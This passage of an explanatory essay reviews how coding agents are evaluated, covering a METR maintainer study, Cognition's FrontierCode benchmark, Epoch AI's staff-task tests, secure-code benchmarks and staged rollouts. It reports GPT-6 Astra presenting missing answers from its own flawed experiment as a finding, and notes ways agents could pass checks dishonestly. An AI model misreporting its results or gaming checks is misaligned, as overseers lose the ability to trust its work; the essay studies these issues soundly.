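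These models came out between mid-2024 and late 2025, and METR warns that newer ones may do better. It doesn't claim that agents can't write code that maintainers would merge. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise after comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems. The maintainers had no CI results. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The study covered three of the benchmark's twelve projects and one harness.

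Unattended agents normally make a single attempt without a reviewer's comments, so METR's point about feedback matters less for them. Its point about instructions is more relevant, because a team can write down its conventions before the agent starts.

### FrontierCode

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to grade code by maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 of the projects' developers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The agent receives a short request and the project's general rules for testing and style, much as a human contributor would.

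Each task has a list of weighted criteria. Some are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets, including non-blocking ones such as readability. An average score of 45% could mean that half of an agent's solutions passed every blocker and averaged 90%, or that three-quarters passed and averaged 60%. Cognition reports the pass rate separately, and a team that plans to accept code unread should look at that first.

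FrontierCode uses ordinary tests and build commands where it can, and adds several other checks:

- Scope checks list the files that an agent may change and limit the number of changed lines. A language model can also check whether the edits stay within a particular part of a file, such as one function.
- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail.
- A tool called mutagent uses a language model to adapt the reference tests to the agent's design. If the tests call `allocate` and the agent has named its function `split_bill`, the tool can change the name.
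- A language model reads the change and judges qualities such as style and design against a written criterion.

Adapting the tests should prevent many false rejects, but it could also cause false accepts. A model that can change a function's name in a test could also change the expected value `[14, 29, 57]` to whatever a faulty program returns. A team that copies the method could check for this by running the adapted tests on a faulty version of the submission, which should still fail.

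Before Cognition accepts a task, the task's author tests its grading criteria. The author first writes a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, and tightens the criteria if it passes. The author then writes a valid solution with a different design. If that solution fails, the criteria are too rigid. Devin also looks for ways to cheat. Finally, the author writes four solutions that should get different scores between 0% and 100%, to check whether the criteria separate good work from mediocre work.

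Lu, Pan and colleagues report that FrontierCode's error rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. But they use that figure for false accepts alone in one place and for both false accepts and false rejects in another, so it isn't clear which error rate is 81% lower.

### Scores on two versions of FrontierCode

At launch in June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 came second on the hardest 50, with 6.3%. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a version with larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with 45.5%. Because the tasks and criteria have changed, comparing that with the June scores wouldn't show how much agents have improved. Cognition did test eight models on both 2.0 and the previous version, 1.1:

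| Model | Score on 1.1 | Score on 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

SWE-2 is Cognition's own model, so the company has a commercial interest in these scores. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the 50.0% as within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower price. To its credit, Cognition also published SWE-2's drop from third place on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0. The model probably didn't drop mainly because Cognition had fitted it to the older version, since its lead over Kimi K3, the model it was trained from, hardly changed (5.8 points on 1.1 and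 6.2 on 2.0). If the training had mostly taught SWE-2 to do well on 1.1, that lead should have shrunk.

Outsiders can check little of this because Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. *FrontierCode 1.1*, a benchmark review by the research group Epoch AI, rates the older version "Not enough info".

Version 2.0 puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that nobody states but that an agent could infer from the request and the code. For example, if a customer complained about a refund bug on a website, a thorough agent would also fix the same bug in the phone app's copy of `allocate`. An ordinary test can check that copy only if the test writer knows it exists.

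Human developers miss such things too. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged. Cognition's reviewers often found that the merged code mishandled rare cases. In one project, an agent found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

### The logging example and the question of taste

One FrontierCode task shows how hard it can be to separate a requirement from a preference. A C++ project printed warnings from many places in its code. The request was to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prefixes each message with `warning:` and prints it to standard error, and to use that function for every warning in the codebase.

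Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of each long warning through `LOG_WARNING()` and printed the remaining lines directly to standard error. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the function, but one of the blockers requires that every line actually does, so Opus's solution scores zero.

`LOG_WARNING()` exists so that a programmer can change how warnings work in one place. If someone later makes it write to a file, Opus's version will send the first line of each long warning to the file and the rest to the screen. Someone could still object that this criterion only records what one maintainer likes, because a user would see no difference now and the request can reasonably mean replacing each piece of code that prints the word `warning:`, which is what Opus did.

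A test can check for that by replacing `LOG_WARNING()` with a version that writes to a file and then looking for stray lines on the screen. Ma and colleagues exposed unused library code in a similar way. Such a test turns part of the argument about structure into a question about how the code behaves after a likely future change. Someone still has to judge how likely the change is, and whether two stray lines justify rejecting working code.

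Using maintainers' taste as the standard isn't much of a problem for a team's own projects, because those maintainers will have to work with the code. It is more of a problem in a benchmark that combines the preferences of 36 projects into one score. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of human changes that their projects had merged, so a different maintainer might well have made the logging rule non-blocking. Cognition could measure how often maintainers agree by having a second maintainer of each project choose the blockers independently. Its launch article describes several rounds of review but doesn't report an agreement rate.

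### Equal benchmark scores, unequal work

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do themselves, with people grading the work by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks, but on the staff tasks Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Fable. None of the models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. They also tended to prefer their own output to better human work, which is a problem when a model has to decide whether its work is good enough to submit.

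The gap may depend heavily on a few tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that an earlier round in October had 11 tasks. If the November round was about as small, two tasks on which one model scored 100% and the other zero would be enough to produce a 17-point gap. Epoch also removes tasks once models can do them, so the average leaves out some of the work that models already do well. For example, it had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

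*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models mostly on tasks other than programming, and found that they did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. But one failure in the October round could easily occur in an unattended agent's work. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A test that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a results file would have passed.

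### Working code with security holes

Security is a harder problem for tests because an attacker looks for inputs that ordinary users never try. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents' working code is also secure. They started with 150 real vulnerabilities, 115 from public records and 35 that security experts had rebuilt from flaws in their companies' code. In one case, a program built a system command from text it received, so an attacker could add their own commands.

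The researchers made three tasks from each vulnerability. In the smallest, they removed only the functions involved and asked the agent to rewrite them. In the other two, the agent had to rewrite whole files or a large part of the project. The specification described what the code should do but did not mention security. Hidden functional tests then checked whether the code worked, and hidden security tests ran a real attack on it.

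The researchers checked the tests on code whose status they already knew:

1. The functional tests had to pass on both the vulnerable code and the repaired code.
2. The security tests had to fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the repaired code.
3. The security tests also had to fail on vulnerable code that contained the repair only as comments. Some of the tests that the researchers inherited had searched the program's text, so an agent could have passed them by adding the right comment.

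Six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at only 25.1% of tasks, and the others ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. Depending on where Fable's functional score fell among the six, between 66% and 73% of its working solutions failed the security tests. Larger tasks lowered functional scores but not security scores, and agents that took more steps didn't write safer code.

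These percentages don't apply to ordinary changes, because every task comes from code that human programmers had once got wrong, and the researchers favoured vulnerabilities that took large repairs. The results show that a passing functional suite is very weak evidence of security in the kinds of code where mistakes are common. They don't show whether agents are worse than people, because the researchers didn't have people attempt the same tasks.

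Agents did worst when security depended on a policy nobody had stated, such as who may see a record. The negative weight in `allocate` is a similar case. A tool can easily try negative weights, but only the program's owner can decide whether `allocate` should refuse them, because a team might conceivably use one to record a discount. Once the owner decides, a single test can enforce the rule.

Newer models seem to have improved more at writing working code than at writing secure code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests with separate functional and security tests. The paper's best setup, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the requests and secure code for 11.8%. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reported figures of 93% and 28% for GPT-5.4 with a different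 harness.

Telling an agent to watch for security problems can make its code work less well. When Zhao, Wang and colleagues had agents identify the likely type of vulnerability, or told them what it was, the code became more secure but functional scores fell by 7 points. *Secure Agentic Coding* describes a system that instead attacks the changed code before accepting it and returns any successful attack to the agent, for up to five rounds. Security improved in every setup the paper reports, and the code mostly kept working. The attacker used the same model as the builder, so the approach doesn't seem to require a stronger model.

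Code can withstand a test attack and still be vulnerable, so *SecureVibeBench* (2025) also runs a static analyser, which searches code for risky patterns without running it. If the analyser finds a new risk, the benchmark labels the code "suspicious" instead of vulnerable, because such patterns are often harmless. An acceptance rule could similarly hold suspicious changes for human review.

A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities may not be good at avoiding them in its own code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that skill at one doesn't carry over to the other. The paper's title points to another risk, which is that unattended agents build on existing code, including its security holes.

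### What a team can learn after release

Only evidence from real use can reveal faults in what Sion and April call the model gap, such as another service sending 10.50 dollars instead of 1050 cents. Teams usually limit the damage with a staged rollout, releasing a new version to a small share of users first. They monitor it for problems and roll back to the old version if necessary.

Suppose `allocate` splits 100,000 bills a day, and the new version handles 1% of them. If it gets every bill wrong and the team takes an hour to notice, about 42 customers receive a wrong bill instead of about 4,200. Staged rollout is much less useful for finding rare faults. A fault that affects one bill in 10,000 has only a 10% chance of occurring on the first day. At 1,000 bills a day, the team would have to wait 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the new version handled 10% of the bills, that would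 take three days, but a serious fault would affect ten times as many people.

The fault also has to be noticeable. The program crashes when it receives 10.50, so an error monitor would report it at once, but a customer who gets back one cent too little probably won't complain. To find that fault, the monitor has to compare each full refund with the original charge, which is the same check as the earlier held-out test, run on real bills. It could also raise an alarm whenever a charge includes a negative share.

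A team can get similar evidence without risking anyone's money by running the old and new versions on the same real bills and showing customers only the old version's answers. If the change was supposed to fix refunds, the two versions should differ only on refunds, and any difference on a charge needs an explanation. This comparison works best for programs like `allocate`, which only return an answer. A program that sends emails or moves money would do so twice unless the team blocked the new version's actions.

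A period without reported failures after release is evidence only about the conditions that occurred during it. For a billing program, that period may not include any bills from the end of the year, when the company sends out most of its refunds. It is also weak evidence of security, because an attacker may not have looked at the program yet.

Rollback restores the old code but doesn't undo what the new code did. The company can't easily recover money paid to the wrong people, and it can't make leaked data secret again. The old version may not run if the new one has changed the format of the stored bills, so the team should practise the rollback on a copy of the data before the release. For an unattended agent, someone also has to set in advance what triggers a rollback, and keep that setting where the agent can't change it.

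Monitoring helps least with poor structure. A second copy of the rounding code works on the day of release and may cause trouble only a year later, when an agent corrects one copy but not the other. By then, other code may depend on both copies, and reverting to the version before the duplication would also remove a year of other work.
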